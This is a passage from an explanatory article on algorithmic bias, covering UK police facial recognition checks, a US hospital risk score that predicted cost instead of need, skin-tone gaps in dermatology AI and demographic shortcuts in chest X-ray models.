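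The police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, examined the checks at the Home Office's request and reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators didn't know that a match was only intelligence, and some didn't do enough to corroborate possible matches before acting on them. In a small number of cases, police acted inappropriately because they relied too heavily on a match. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some users had searched with blurred pictures or pictures containing several faces. According to CaraComp, forces don't always log their searches, which makes mistakes hard to trace.

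One wrongful arrest shows how the checks can fail. In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a British Asian software engineer from Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away, as Wilding (2026), in *The rise of facial recognition policing*, describes. Choudhury offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime, but officers took him into custody anyway, according to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. Police had his photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him once before, in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. (Some forces also run their own face searches, so the mistake may not have come from the national database.)

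In 2023 the biometrics commissioner for England and Wales estimated that the database held "probably several million" images unlawfully, according to Computer Weekly. The inspectors also found that forces were still keeping custody images they should have deleted. Deleting all these images would reduce false positives at any threshold, and police would lose only those correct matches they had no right to make.

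Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, questioned whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He called convenience a weak reason to override people's rights and pointed out that wrong matches also waste police time. The inspectors' findings strengthen this objection, because the case for a low threshold depends on careful checking of matches.

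### Whether a better algorithm removes the conflict

Police have to trade missed suspects against false matches only because some strangers score higher than some of the people police are looking for, and a better algorithm separates their scores. The Home Office has chosen a replacement algorithm from Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test of it on the same volunteers' photographs. On Idemia's scale, which is unrelated to Cognitec's, the right person never scored below 3981 and no stranger scored above 3051. With any threshold between those scores, searches in the test found every suspect who was in the database and returned no strangers, whatever the suspect's group.

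Gaps reappeared outside that range, though they were smaller than Cognitec's. At a threshold of 2010, the false positive rate was 5% overall, 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. The differences by sex and ethnicity at that setting could have been due to chance, but the difference by age was statistically significant. At a threshold of 7727, there were no false positives, but the hit rate was 90% for Black women and 98% for Asian men.

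In police use, the range of perfect thresholds will probably be narrower and may disappear. A search of 19 million images is likely to find a stranger who scores above 3051, and a poor picture can lower the right person's score below 3981. If the two sets of scores overlap, police will again have to choose between missing suspects and returning strangers.

Newer algorithms can still have large gaps in error rates between groups. With the best-performing system as of March 2025, false positives were 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men between 35 and 50, according to research that CaraComp attributes to the Federation of American Scientists. Like the hundredfold gap in the Cognitec test, this ratio doesn't show how common the errors are, since the lower rate may be close to zero. The US standards institute, NIST, also tests algorithms for such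 gaps. The Cognitec version in the UK database dates from 2020, and NIST has recorded improvements in later versions, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Police could therefore have had a better algorithm without changing supplier.

In December 2025 the Home Office planned to start operational tests of the Idemia algorithm in early 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on November 4, says forces will be able to adopt a new algorithm from 2027 and that tests have proven it "without bias". The laboratory's results support that description only for clear photographs and a suitable threshold.

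The same announcement proposes a law requiring independent tests of police technology for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using technology that breaks the rules. The government plans to put these measures in its Police Reform Bill, and the biometrics commissioner supports them but wants Parliament to define the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

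The announcement doesn't specify a threshold or a maximum gap between groups. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that laboratory evidence will guide the recommended settings, but that police can consider later changes "as a matter of operational policy". Police chiefs could therefore face the same decision again if forces find that the new algorithm returns too few leads.

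## A hospital risk score that predicted the wrong thing

Hospitals have no record of which patients most need extra help, so the companies that build their software have to predict something measurable instead. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial score whose manufacturer had chosen to predict health care costs. The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but it ranked many Black patients below healthier white patients.

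### Equal scores, unequal health

Health systems used the score to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programs, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, American health systems and insurers apply such scores to about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, the software automatically identified patients for the program if their scores were in the top 3%. It referred the rest of the top 45% to their own doctors, who considered whether to enroll them.

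The researchers had the score's inputs, its label and the patients' later medical records, which outsiders rarely see together. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients between 2013 and 2015, all insured. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Test results also showed that Black patients had worse blood pressure, cholesterol, anemia and kidney function than white patients with the same score. Their diabetes was more severe too, by an amount that other research links to a 30% difference in mortality.

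The researchers simulated the program without the gap by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### How cost understated illness

The bias arose in four steps:

1. The model took a patient's insurance claims from one year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, but not race. It learned to predict the patient's total medical costs in the next year.
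2. Sicker patients usually cost more, so a ranking by predicted cost looks like a ranking by need.
3. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than white patients.
4. A model that predicts costs correctly will therefore tend to score a Black patient below an equally sick white patient. It doesn't need to know anyone's race, because last year's claims already reflect who has been getting less care.

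Insurance doesn't remove every obstacle to care. Obermeyer and colleagues mention transport, child care and time off work, as well as discrimination and distrust of doctors. The hospital's Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits than white patients with similar health, and more of their costs came from emergency visits and dialysis.

A model can predict cost perfectly and still be a poor measure of need. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on white patients and $1,500 on Black patients. Each group has 100 people with two conditions, 100 with three and 100 with four. The model predicts every patient's cost to the dollar, and the program enrolls everyone whose predicted cost is above $5,000.

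| Chronic conditions | White patients' cost, predicted and actual | Black patients' cost, predicted and actual |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| 3 | $6,000 (selected) | $4,500 |
| 4 | $8,000 (selected) | $6,000 (selected) |

The model predicts cost perfectly, so it is calibrated for cost in both groups and satisfies equalized odds for predicting who will cost more than $5,000. But if everyone with three or more conditions needs the program, the model misses half of the Black patients who need it and none of the white patients who do. A fairness metric calculated from the cost label can't detect this, because the unfairness is in the label.

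The real score was less accurate than the invented one but had the same flaw. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059, so an auditor who checked calibration for cost would have found little wrong. A check for demographic parity would have been even more misleading. The published figures imply that the score selected about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients in a given year, which appears to favor Black patients. But Black patients also had more chronic conditions, 1.9 on average compared with 1.2 for white patients.

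### What other labels would have selected

The researchers then trained three models of their own, without race as an input, that differed only in the label they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of active chronic conditions. The table shows the share of each outcome that came from the 3% of patients each model ranked highest, using records held back from training.

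| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black share of patients selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on chronic conditions is about a quarter worse than the model trained on cost by the measure in the first column, but about 40% better by the measure in the third. The industry judged its products by the first measure, and a Society of Actuaries comparison of ten leading algorithms measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Wick and colleagues had to corrupt records on purpose to show that a bad label can make a fairer model look less accurate, but the third column's results came from real medical records.

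Predicting cost was still defensible, since the program was partly meant to save money. But care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and the chronic conditions model predicted avoidable costs almost as well as the total cost model did.

None of the three models selected a group that was close to 46.5% Black. The simulation that produced that figure used the illnesses patients turned out to have, and that information isn't available when a model makes its predictions. The simulation also never moved a sick white patient from below the cutoff to above it. The 26.7% figure is a better guide to what a new label would do in practice.

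Doctors did little to correct the ranking, although they could see patients' records. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have given 26.9%.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the label to an index that combined health with cost, keeping the model's inputs and training method the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Some of that improvement is expected, because the new label included health,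 which the test also measured. Still, the change required neither a fairness constraint nor the use of race in the model.

### Why a better label is hard to find

Researchers call this problem label choice bias. It is a failure of measurement validity, the extent to which a measurement captures the idea it is supposed to represent. In the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a later guide quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), Obermeyer and others reported finding that algorithms aimed at the wrong target were "far more common" than algorithms that had the right target but missed it for some groups.

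Chronic conditions reflect need more closely than cost does, but the records include only diagnosed conditions. The Black patients in the hospital study were sicker than the white patients yet made fewer outpatient visits, 4.3 a year compared with 4.9, so doctors had fewer chances to diagnose them. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes the same problem with diabetes. A model can be well calibrated for predicting diagnoses and still underestimate the true risk of people who seldom see a doctor. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) adds that diagnosis codes exist mainly for billing and can be wrong. If more of the Black patients' illnesses went undiagnosed than the white patients', the true gap at the cutoff was wider than the recorded 4.8 conditions versus 3.8.

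Avoidable cost has a different weakness, which is that it depends on patients' access to care. A patient who goes to the emergency room because no clinic has an appointment will look needier than an equally sick patient who gets an appointment, and a patient who can't reach any doctor or hospital will look healthy. Blood tests measure illness more directly, but only in people whom someone decided to test. A hospital could instead ask its doctors to rate each patient's need, but the label would then depend on the doctors' judgment, as the label in Amsterdam's welfare check depended on caseworkers' judgments.

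Even a perfect measure of illness would only be a proxy for how much patients gain from extra care. Hospitals assume that the sickest gain the most, but a nurse's calls may help someone with uncontrolled diabetes more than someone with five well-managed conditions. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the term "omitted payoffs bias" for cases like this, where the label leaves out something people care about.

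A hospital that has only cost data can still improve its score. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) reanalyzed data from the hospital study and found that removing some inputs can make a score both more accurate about need and more equitable. Suppose two patients have the same diagnoses, but one lives far from any clinic. A model that uses distance predicts that this patient will cost less and ranks them lower. Without distance, the model predicts cost less accurately but correctly ranks the two patients as equally ill. This is consistent with Liang and colleagues' proof that a designer who already has group identity is always worse off discarding other informative inputs, because that proof assumes the label is correct.

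Standard fairness methods can also help. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy, 2019) found the same bias in models trained on a national survey. Simple adjustments made the health of Black and white people in the top tenth of predictions more similar. With either method, though, a hospital needs some measure of health to check whether the change worked.

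### What has changed in US health rules

Obermeyer and colleagues hoped that the manufacturer would use a better label in a future version of the score and that its competitors would follow. Outsiders can't easily check how many have, because most such software is proprietary. There is also no agreed quantitative method for routinely testing deployed models for bias, according to *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024).

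The federal government added rules on these tools in 2024 and 2025 and has since weakened some of them. A regulation under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination through "patient care decision support tools" (AGORA, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*). Hospitals must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, according to a letter from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). They must then try to reduce the risk that using those tools will lead to discrimination (regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile, 2024).

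The duty to look for risky tools therefore depends on a tool's inputs, but the hospital score's fault was in its label. The score used age and sex, so the duty would probably have covered it. The duty would not have covered a version without them, which could have had the same racial bias, although the general ban would still have applied.

A court has struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that concern gender identity. The provision on decision tools isn't among those listed in the Federal Register (2026), and HHS (2026) says the core protections remain in effect.

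In July 2026, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programs. It will now consider a statistical gap only as possible evidence of intent. That would make a score like this one hard to challenge, because its bias appears to have been unintentional. LeadingAge, which represents nonprofit providers of care for older people, notes that the change is limited to Title VI, under which individuals already couldn't sue over disparate impact. However, Section 1557's ban on racial discrimination comes from Title VI, so it is unclear how far Section 1557 still covers unintended gaps.

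Hospitals will also be entitled to less information. Since January 2025, federally certified health record software has had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include the tool's intended use, the data it learned from and how well it performs. A careful reader of such a list might have noticed that a tool for finding sick patients had learned from spending. The government dropped this requirement in a rule it finalized on October 26, 2026, and expects the rule to save $1.55 billion in total (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026). Most of the changes take effect in late December and the rest on January 1, according to the text of the rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026).

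### Auditing the objective first

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, use the hospital score to argue that auditors should examine a system's objective as well as its error rates. The model, they write, was "competently predicting the wrong thing". If an audit begins after an institution has chosen the objective, it may certify an unfair policy. They want auditors to establish who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered, which proxies they used and why those proxies represent the real goal. They also want the people affected to have a say in the objective before anyone uses the system. (They write that a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share to 46.5%, but that figure comes from the simulation of equal health at the margin, not from a new label.)

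In its voluntary risk framework, NIST already asks organizations to document a system's purpose and decide whether to use AI at all. Ragnedda and Ruiu complain that such requirements are scattered and often optional, and that they don't make clear who has the authority to challenge a system's purpose.

The researchers found the problem by linking the scores to medical records and comparing the health of patients with the same score. An auditor would need the same access, and a measure of need that isn't based on bills. Asking the manufacturer to justify its proxy might not have been enough, because it could have answered that the program was meant to save money, that sicker patients cost more and that the whole industry predicted cost.

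## Skin and face images: what more diverse data repairs

More records of Black patients would not have repaired the hospital score, because its label was wrong. For software that looks for skin cancer in photographs, a biopsy provides a good label, but developers have trained most of these models on pictures of light skin, with few examples of dark skin.

### Skin-cancer software on light and dark skin

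*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test set called Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI). It contains 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics, each with a biopsy result. The researchers sorted patients by Fitzpatrick type, a scale that runs from very light skin (I) to very dark skin (VI), and matched the 207 images of dark skin (V and VI) with 208 of light skin (I and II) that had a similar mix of diagnoses, ages, sexes and photo dates.

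They then tested three well-known models that sort lesions into benign and malignant. The table shows each model's ranking quality, measured by AUC.

| | ModelDerm | DeepDerm | HAM 10000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test images | 0.93–0.94 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| All DDI images | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| DDI, light skin | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| DDI, dark skin | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Light skin, after fine-tuning | not tested | 0.72 | 0.74 |
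| Dark skin, after fine-tuning | not tested | 0.74 | 0.77 |

At the threshold chosen on its original images, DeepDerm caught 34 of the 49 malignant lesions on light skin and 11 of the 48 on dark skin. ModelDerm caught 20 on light skin and 6 on dark skin. HAM 10000 ranked lesions by likelihood of malignancy better than the other two, but it classified most of them as benign regardless of skin tone, so its threshold was badly wrong for the new images.

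The last two rows show results for two of the models after the researchers fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on DDI images. The gap between light and dark skin closed without levelling down, since results improved for both groups. But both models remained well below their original scores. The fine-tuning images also came from the same clinics as the test images, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere.

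Changing the training method without adding diverse images did not work. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, the researchers retrained DeepDerm with three methods designed to protect the worst-served group. The best of them scored 0.62 on light skin and 0.50 on dark skin, almost the same as before. This was a fairly weak test, though, because the methods require a group label for each image. The old images had no record of skin tone, so the researchers grouped them by source instead.

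### Newer models and unfamiliar diseases

More recent studies still find gaps between skin tones. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) reports that the diagnostic accuracy of SkinGPT-4, a language model for skin conditions, differed by 0.10 between the lightest and darkest skin. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a review of 18 studies, found a high average AUC of about 0.88, but accuracy tended to be lower on darker skin and fell substantially in community clinics and on smartphone photos.

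However, skin tone may not be the main reason these models fail. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) point out that a clinic with more dark-skinned patients often sees different diseases too, such as eczema and scabies, which rarely appear in collections of cancer images. They tried to separate the effects of skin tone and disease using four image models. One had learned from skin-cancer images, two (DermLIP and MONET) from broader dermatology collections, and one (DINOv3) from ordinary photographs. They trained only a simple classifier on top of each model. The figures are balanced accuracy.

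| Model | Cancer images | Mostly other diseases | Gap between best and worst skin-tone group in DDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer model | 62% | 21% | 14 points |
| DermLIP | 52% | 36% | 14 points |
| MONET | 52% | 34% | 10 points |
| DINOv3 | 47% | 31% | 18 points |

The cancer model's 21% is not much better than the 14% expected from guessing among the seven disease categories. The gaps between skin tones are smaller and inconsistent, with the cancer model doing worst on the lightest skin and DINOv3 on the darkest.

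These results are good evidence that unfamiliar diseases matter, but weaker evidence that skin tone doesn't. The skin-tone test had only 55 to 77 images per group, so even a model that worked equally well on all three groups would typically show a gap of about 10 points between the best and worst by chance. The columns also measure different tasks, since the skin-tone test only involved classifying lesions as malignant or not. DINOv3, which had no special training in skin disease, lost 16 points on the unfamiliar diseases, so part of the cancer model's 41-point drop probably happened because the test was harder.

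The older study's results partly match the newer one's. When Daneshjou and colleagues left out uncommon diseases, all three models improved, and the performance gap between light and dark skin disappeared for ModelDerm but remained for the other two. ModelDerm had been trained on images of white and Asian patients, and the other two mostly on images of white patients.

A clinic may not need many new images to adapt a model. With ten labeled examples per disease category, DermLIP reached 41%, slightly above its score with the full training set. The cancer model stayed at 19%, so the choice of starting model mattered more than the amount of local data.

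### Why a rare group gets worse predictions

Training adjusts a model to make its average error as small as possible. If 3 of every 100 training images show dark skin, a model can get all three wrong and still be right 97% of the time, so correcting those mistakes reduces the average error only slightly. The model also has few examples from which to learn features specific to dark skin. Redness, for instance, is harder to capture in photographs of dark skin. If the only three malignant examples on dark skin happen to include a ruler, the model may learn to associate rulers with malignancy.

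*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's error into three parts, one of which is bias in the statistical sense, not prejudice.

- **Variance** is error that depends on which examples happened to be in the training set. A model trained on a different batch of images would make different mistakes. More images from the group reduce it.
- **Bias** is error from a model that can't represent the true pattern, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. It persists even with unlimited data, and reducing it takes a more suitable model.
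- **Noise** is error that no model could avoid with the information it has. Two lesions may look identical in a photograph when only one is malignant. Reducing it takes new information, such as the patient's history or a close-up through a skin microscope.

More images of the same kind reduce only variance. If noise is greater for one group, even the best possible model will have unequal errors. A developer can then equalize them only by collecting new kinds of information or by making the model less accurate for the other group.

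When Chen and colleagues predicted people's incomes from census data, increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 shrank the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%. They estimated that with unlimited data a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain, along with an 8-point gap in false positive rates. A group's share of the data is also a poor guide to how accurate a model will be for that group. In another experiment, which predicted deaths in intensive care, Hispanic patients got the most accurate predictions, although they made up only 3% of the data and white patients made up 71%.

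Chen and colleagues argue that people should investigate these causes before giving up accuracy for fairness. If the gap comes from variance, collecting more data costs money but improves both fairness and accuracy.

### Where the next 1,000 images do most good

Suppose a group's error is a fixed floor plus a/√n, where n is the number of training images from that group. The floor comes from bias and noise, and a/√n comes from variance. Let a be 200 percentage points for every group, so a group with 10,000 images has an error 2 points above its floor. Group A makes up 80% of patients, and Groups B and C make up 10% each.

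| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images now | 10,000 | 400 | 2,500 |
| Floor | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Error now | 12.0% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Error with 1,000 more images | 11.9% | 15.3% | 23.4% |
| Fall in overall error | 0.07 points | 0.47 points | 0.06 points |

The next 1,000 images should come from Group B, where they would help both fairness and accuracy. Group C has the highest error, but most of that error is the floor, which more images can't reduce, so collecting them there would waste most of the effort.

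Fairness and accuracy eventually conflict. After 2,000 extra images, Group B's error is 14.1%, still two points above Group A's. Another 1,000 images from Group B would lower overall error by 0.065 points, compared with 0.074 points for 1,000 from Group A. From this point on, a developer who cares only about overall accuracy would collect more images from Group A, the majority.

Images from one group can also help another, which this example ignores. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, use a formula that allows for it:

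group error = σ²/nᵍᵖ + τ²/nᑫ + floor

Here nᵍ is the number of images from the group and n is the number from everyone. The exponents p and q set how quickly extra data help. A group with a large σ needs its own data, while a group with a large τ benefits from anyone's data. If p is the same for every group, overall error is lowest when each group's share of the training data is proportional to (population share × σ²) raised to the power 1/(p + 1).

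If two groups have equal σ and p = ½, as in the square-root example, overall accuracy is highest when a group that makes up 10% of patients supplies about 19% of the images. This holds even without a fairness requirement.

Rolf and colleagues varied each group's share of the training data in five data sets. Overall error was similar across a wide range of splits, but each group's own error could change considerably, so developers can often use more data from a badly served group with little increase in overall error. In the skin lesion data, images of older patients improved results for patients under 55, but images of the younger patients did little for the older ones. Giving more weight to the few images of a rare group helped, but less than a better mix of images would have.

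The ideal split between groups is hard to work out in advance. Rolf and colleagues tried ten times to estimate it from a small pilot sample of book reviews. The splits they chose lowered the worst group's error without raising overall error. But for the largest new sample, the recommended share for one group ranged from almost nothing to 82% across the ten tries.

In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025, revised October 2026), Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney study a lender or hospital that must use one linear model for two groups. If the lender or hospital already knows how people's characteristics vary within each group, it should collect more outcome data from a group when it gives that group more weight, when the group's outcomes are noisier, and when its members' characteristics vary more. If one group's noise has twice the standard deviation of the other's and the groups are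 otherwise alike, the noisier group should supply two-thirds of the data.

Under this rule, a group with 10% of the weight and no other differences would supply 10% of the data, not 19%. The two results differ because Rolf and colleagues assume that each group needs examples of its own. In the shared linear model, a group with little weight has little influence, so estimating its pattern poorly does less damage. But if the designer must also use the same sample to learn how characteristics vary, and the groups follow very different patterns, the best split moves towards half and half, even if one group has more weight.

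Including equal numbers of people from each group doesn't guarantee equal accuracy either. In a simulation by Fallah and colleagues with 30 people from each group, the group with more varied characteristics lost more accuracy from the shortage of data. All their experiments used simulated data, so the exact splits may not suit image models.

### Why the test images must be diverse too

A developer has to know about an accuracy gap before collecting data to close it. Suppose a model is right about 90% of images of light skin and 50% of images of dark skin. If only 3% of the test images show dark skin, its overall accuracy is almost 89%, which doesn't reveal the gap. *Towards Realization of Augmented Intelligence in Dermatology* (2021) describes test data much like this, with under 3% of cases from the second-darkest skin type and a single case from the darkest.

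Reporting results separately for each group helps only if the groups are large enough. DeepDerm caught 11 of 48 malignant lesions on dark skin, or 23%, but with so few lesions its true rate could plausibly be from 13% to 37%.

The best-known example of such a test is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru examined commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. They reported results for each combination of sex and skin tone and found large differences that overall accuracy had hidden. According to Rolf and colleagues, companies responded by collecting more data on the groups their software served badly, and the software often became more accurate overall as well.

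Many later test sets used pictures from the web without the subjects' consent. In November 2025, Sony AI released an alternative, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), along with a paper in *Nature*. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes 10,318 images of 1,981 people, all of whom consented and were due at least their local minimum wage. The subjects come from more than 80 countries and areas, according to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE*. Developers can use the images to check software that, for example, detects faces, verifies identity or edits pictures.

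Nature Asia reports that FHIBE can reveal a wider variety of biases than was previously possible, but that its creators found the work "challenging and expensive". The work involved four suppliers, which Sony chose from ten candidates, and 480 people who labeled or checked the images, about one for every 21 pictures.

Even so, Sony missed its goal of including similar numbers of people in each of 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry. The collection has too many young people and too few older people and people with lighter skin. Subjects had to pass a short English test. Sony also excluded residents of mainland China and of four US states, including California and Texas, probably because of privacy laws.

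Developers generally may not train models on FHIBE, which keeps the images useful for testing. A company that uses FHIBE to find a gap must therefore get the missing training images elsewhere.

### Privacy and consent

Checking for unfairness requires the kind of information people most want to keep private. FHIBE's creators collected each person's age, ancestry and skin tone and, from those willing to share it, disability and pregnancy status. They removed names and publish the most sensitive items only as totals, but Hutiri and Hoag acknowledge that they can't guarantee anonymity for pictures of people. Skin images are also personal, even without names, and *Towards Realization of Augmented Intelligence in Dermatology* recommends tracking them so that patients can have theirs removed.

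The burden of collecting more diverse data falls mainly on the groups that existing data leave out. Rolf and colleagues warn that a drive to collect more data from a particular group can expose its members to extra surveillance or bypass their consent. Paying volunteers, as Sony did, avoids the worst of these harms but makes each image more expensive, and the people who volunteer may differ from those who don't.

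### What more images may not repair

A data set can have equal numbers of people from every ethnic group and still contain images from only one kind of camera, in one kind of lighting, of a few diseases. In a 2019 competition for skin-lesion software, the best entry's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% on familiar images to 58.8% on images chosen to reflect the variety in real clinics, according to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*. The skin-tone categories are also rough, because the Fitzpatrick scale describes how skin reacts to sunlight, not its color.

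Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested which kinds of balance make a difference. They kept the amount of training data fixed and varied one group's share from zero to 100%. For some groups this changed nothing; a chest X-ray model, for example, was equally accurate for older patients whether or not its final round of training included any. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its final round of training included none of them. With two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing it by type of scan or angle of view raised accuracy by two or three percentage points.

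Their explanation is that a group's share of the data matters when a model represents that group's images differently from other groups' images. Developers can measure this difference before collecting more data. The finding doesn't contradict the results on dark skin, because most of these models had already learned from some images of every group, and the researchers divided up a fixed amount of data instead of adding more. Alloula and colleagues warn that companies could use the finding as an excuse not to invest in data on marginalized groups.

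Data from a new source can even make a model worse. Alloula and colleagues cite two studies in which models did better in a particular setting after training on part of the data than on all of it. Suppose a developer adds 1,000 images of dark skin from a cancer hospital where nearly every lesion is malignant. The model may learn to treat dark skin, or that hospital's camera, as a sign of cancer, and then give dark-skinned patients elsewhere more false alarms. (Chest X-ray models can have similar trouble when they move between hospitals.)

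Extra images also do little good if their labels are wrong, as they were for the hospital score. Many developers have dermatologists label pictures by eye. When three dermatologists did this for the DDI images, their majority vote caught 72% of the malignant lesions on light skin and 59% of those on dark skin. For common diseases, the figures were 93% and 62%. A developer who collected thousands more pictures of dark skin and labeled them this way would train the model to classify many cancers as harmless. If the test images were labeled the same way, those missed cancers would be scored as correct answers.

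Biopsies avoid most of this problem, but doctors seldom biopsy a lesion that looks harmless, so DDI contains an unusual number of doubtful cases. This makes DDI harder than everyday practice for both software and dermatologists. The dataset also leaves out any cancer that a doctor looked at and dismissed. If doctors overlook more cancers on dark skin, most of the missing images will show dark skin.

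## Chest X-ray models: fairness that does not carry over to a new hospital

A hospital that buys an X-ray model usually gets one that a company trained on other hospitals' patients. Even if the company used diverse images and accurate labels and closed every gap between groups, the gaps can return when the patients change. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied how often this happens.

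The researchers trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on five other collections: two from Bethesda in Maryland, and one each from Stanford in California, Alicante in Spain and Hanoi in Vietnam. Each model checked for only one result: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or "no finding", meaning the X-ray shows no disease. The models also differed in training method, settings and the groups the researchers were trying to treat equally, which they defined by age, race, sex, or sex and race together.

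The collections differ in how common disease is. About 40% of the Boston images show no disease, compared with 10% of the Stanford images. Collapsed lungs appear in 0.3% of the Alicante images and 28% of the images in one Bethesda collection.

The study defined fairness as equal rates of underdiagnosis, meaning that the model classifies sick patients as healthy equally often in each group. This is the false negative rate for the three diseases and the false positive rate for "no finding", where a positive result means the model classified the patient as healthy. Ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups, even on images from the Boston hospital.

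### Age, sex and race as clues to disease

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* that radiologists can barely tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray. Image models, however, can often infer it. If a disease is more common in one group, a model can use the group as a clue to the disease. Researchers call this a demographic shortcut.

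Suppose a hospital's heart clinic sees 1,000 older and 1,000 younger patients, and 80% of the older ones and 20% of the younger ones have an enlarged heart. The heart looks large on the X-ray in 70% of patients who have the condition and 30% of those who don't. One model flags patients whose heart looks large. Another infers age and flags every older patient and no younger ones. A second hospital, which treats many young people with inherited heart disease, then adopts both models. It also sees 1,000 patients in each age group, but 40% of the older ones and 60% of the younger ones have an enlarged heart.

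| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, going by appearance | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy, going by age | 80% | 40% |
| Sick younger patients missed, going by appearance | 60 of 200 | 180 of 600 |
| Sick younger patients missed, going by age | 200 of 200 | 600 of 600 |

Training at the first hospital would favor the age shortcut, because it is ten points more accurate there. The shortcut is already unfair at that hospital, since it misses every younger patient who is sick. At the second hospital, it is also less accurate than a coin toss.

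A model is sometimes right to use age or sex. Sex has a real effect on the risk of breast cancer, for example, and Yang and colleagues say a model should rely on sex as much as that effect justifies.

To measure how much demographic information a model contained, the researchers froze the part that turns an X-ray into a list of numbers, called features. They trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's group from those features. A higher AUC for this classifier means the features contain more information about the group.

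Models that held more demographic information also tended to have larger gaps in underdiagnosis between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in the "no finding" models, 0.71 for race in the models for fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in the models for collapsed lungs. This doesn't prove that the information caused the gaps, because a model can hold information about age without using it to predict disease.

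### Correcting a model at its home hospital

Yang and colleagues tested two main kinds of correction:

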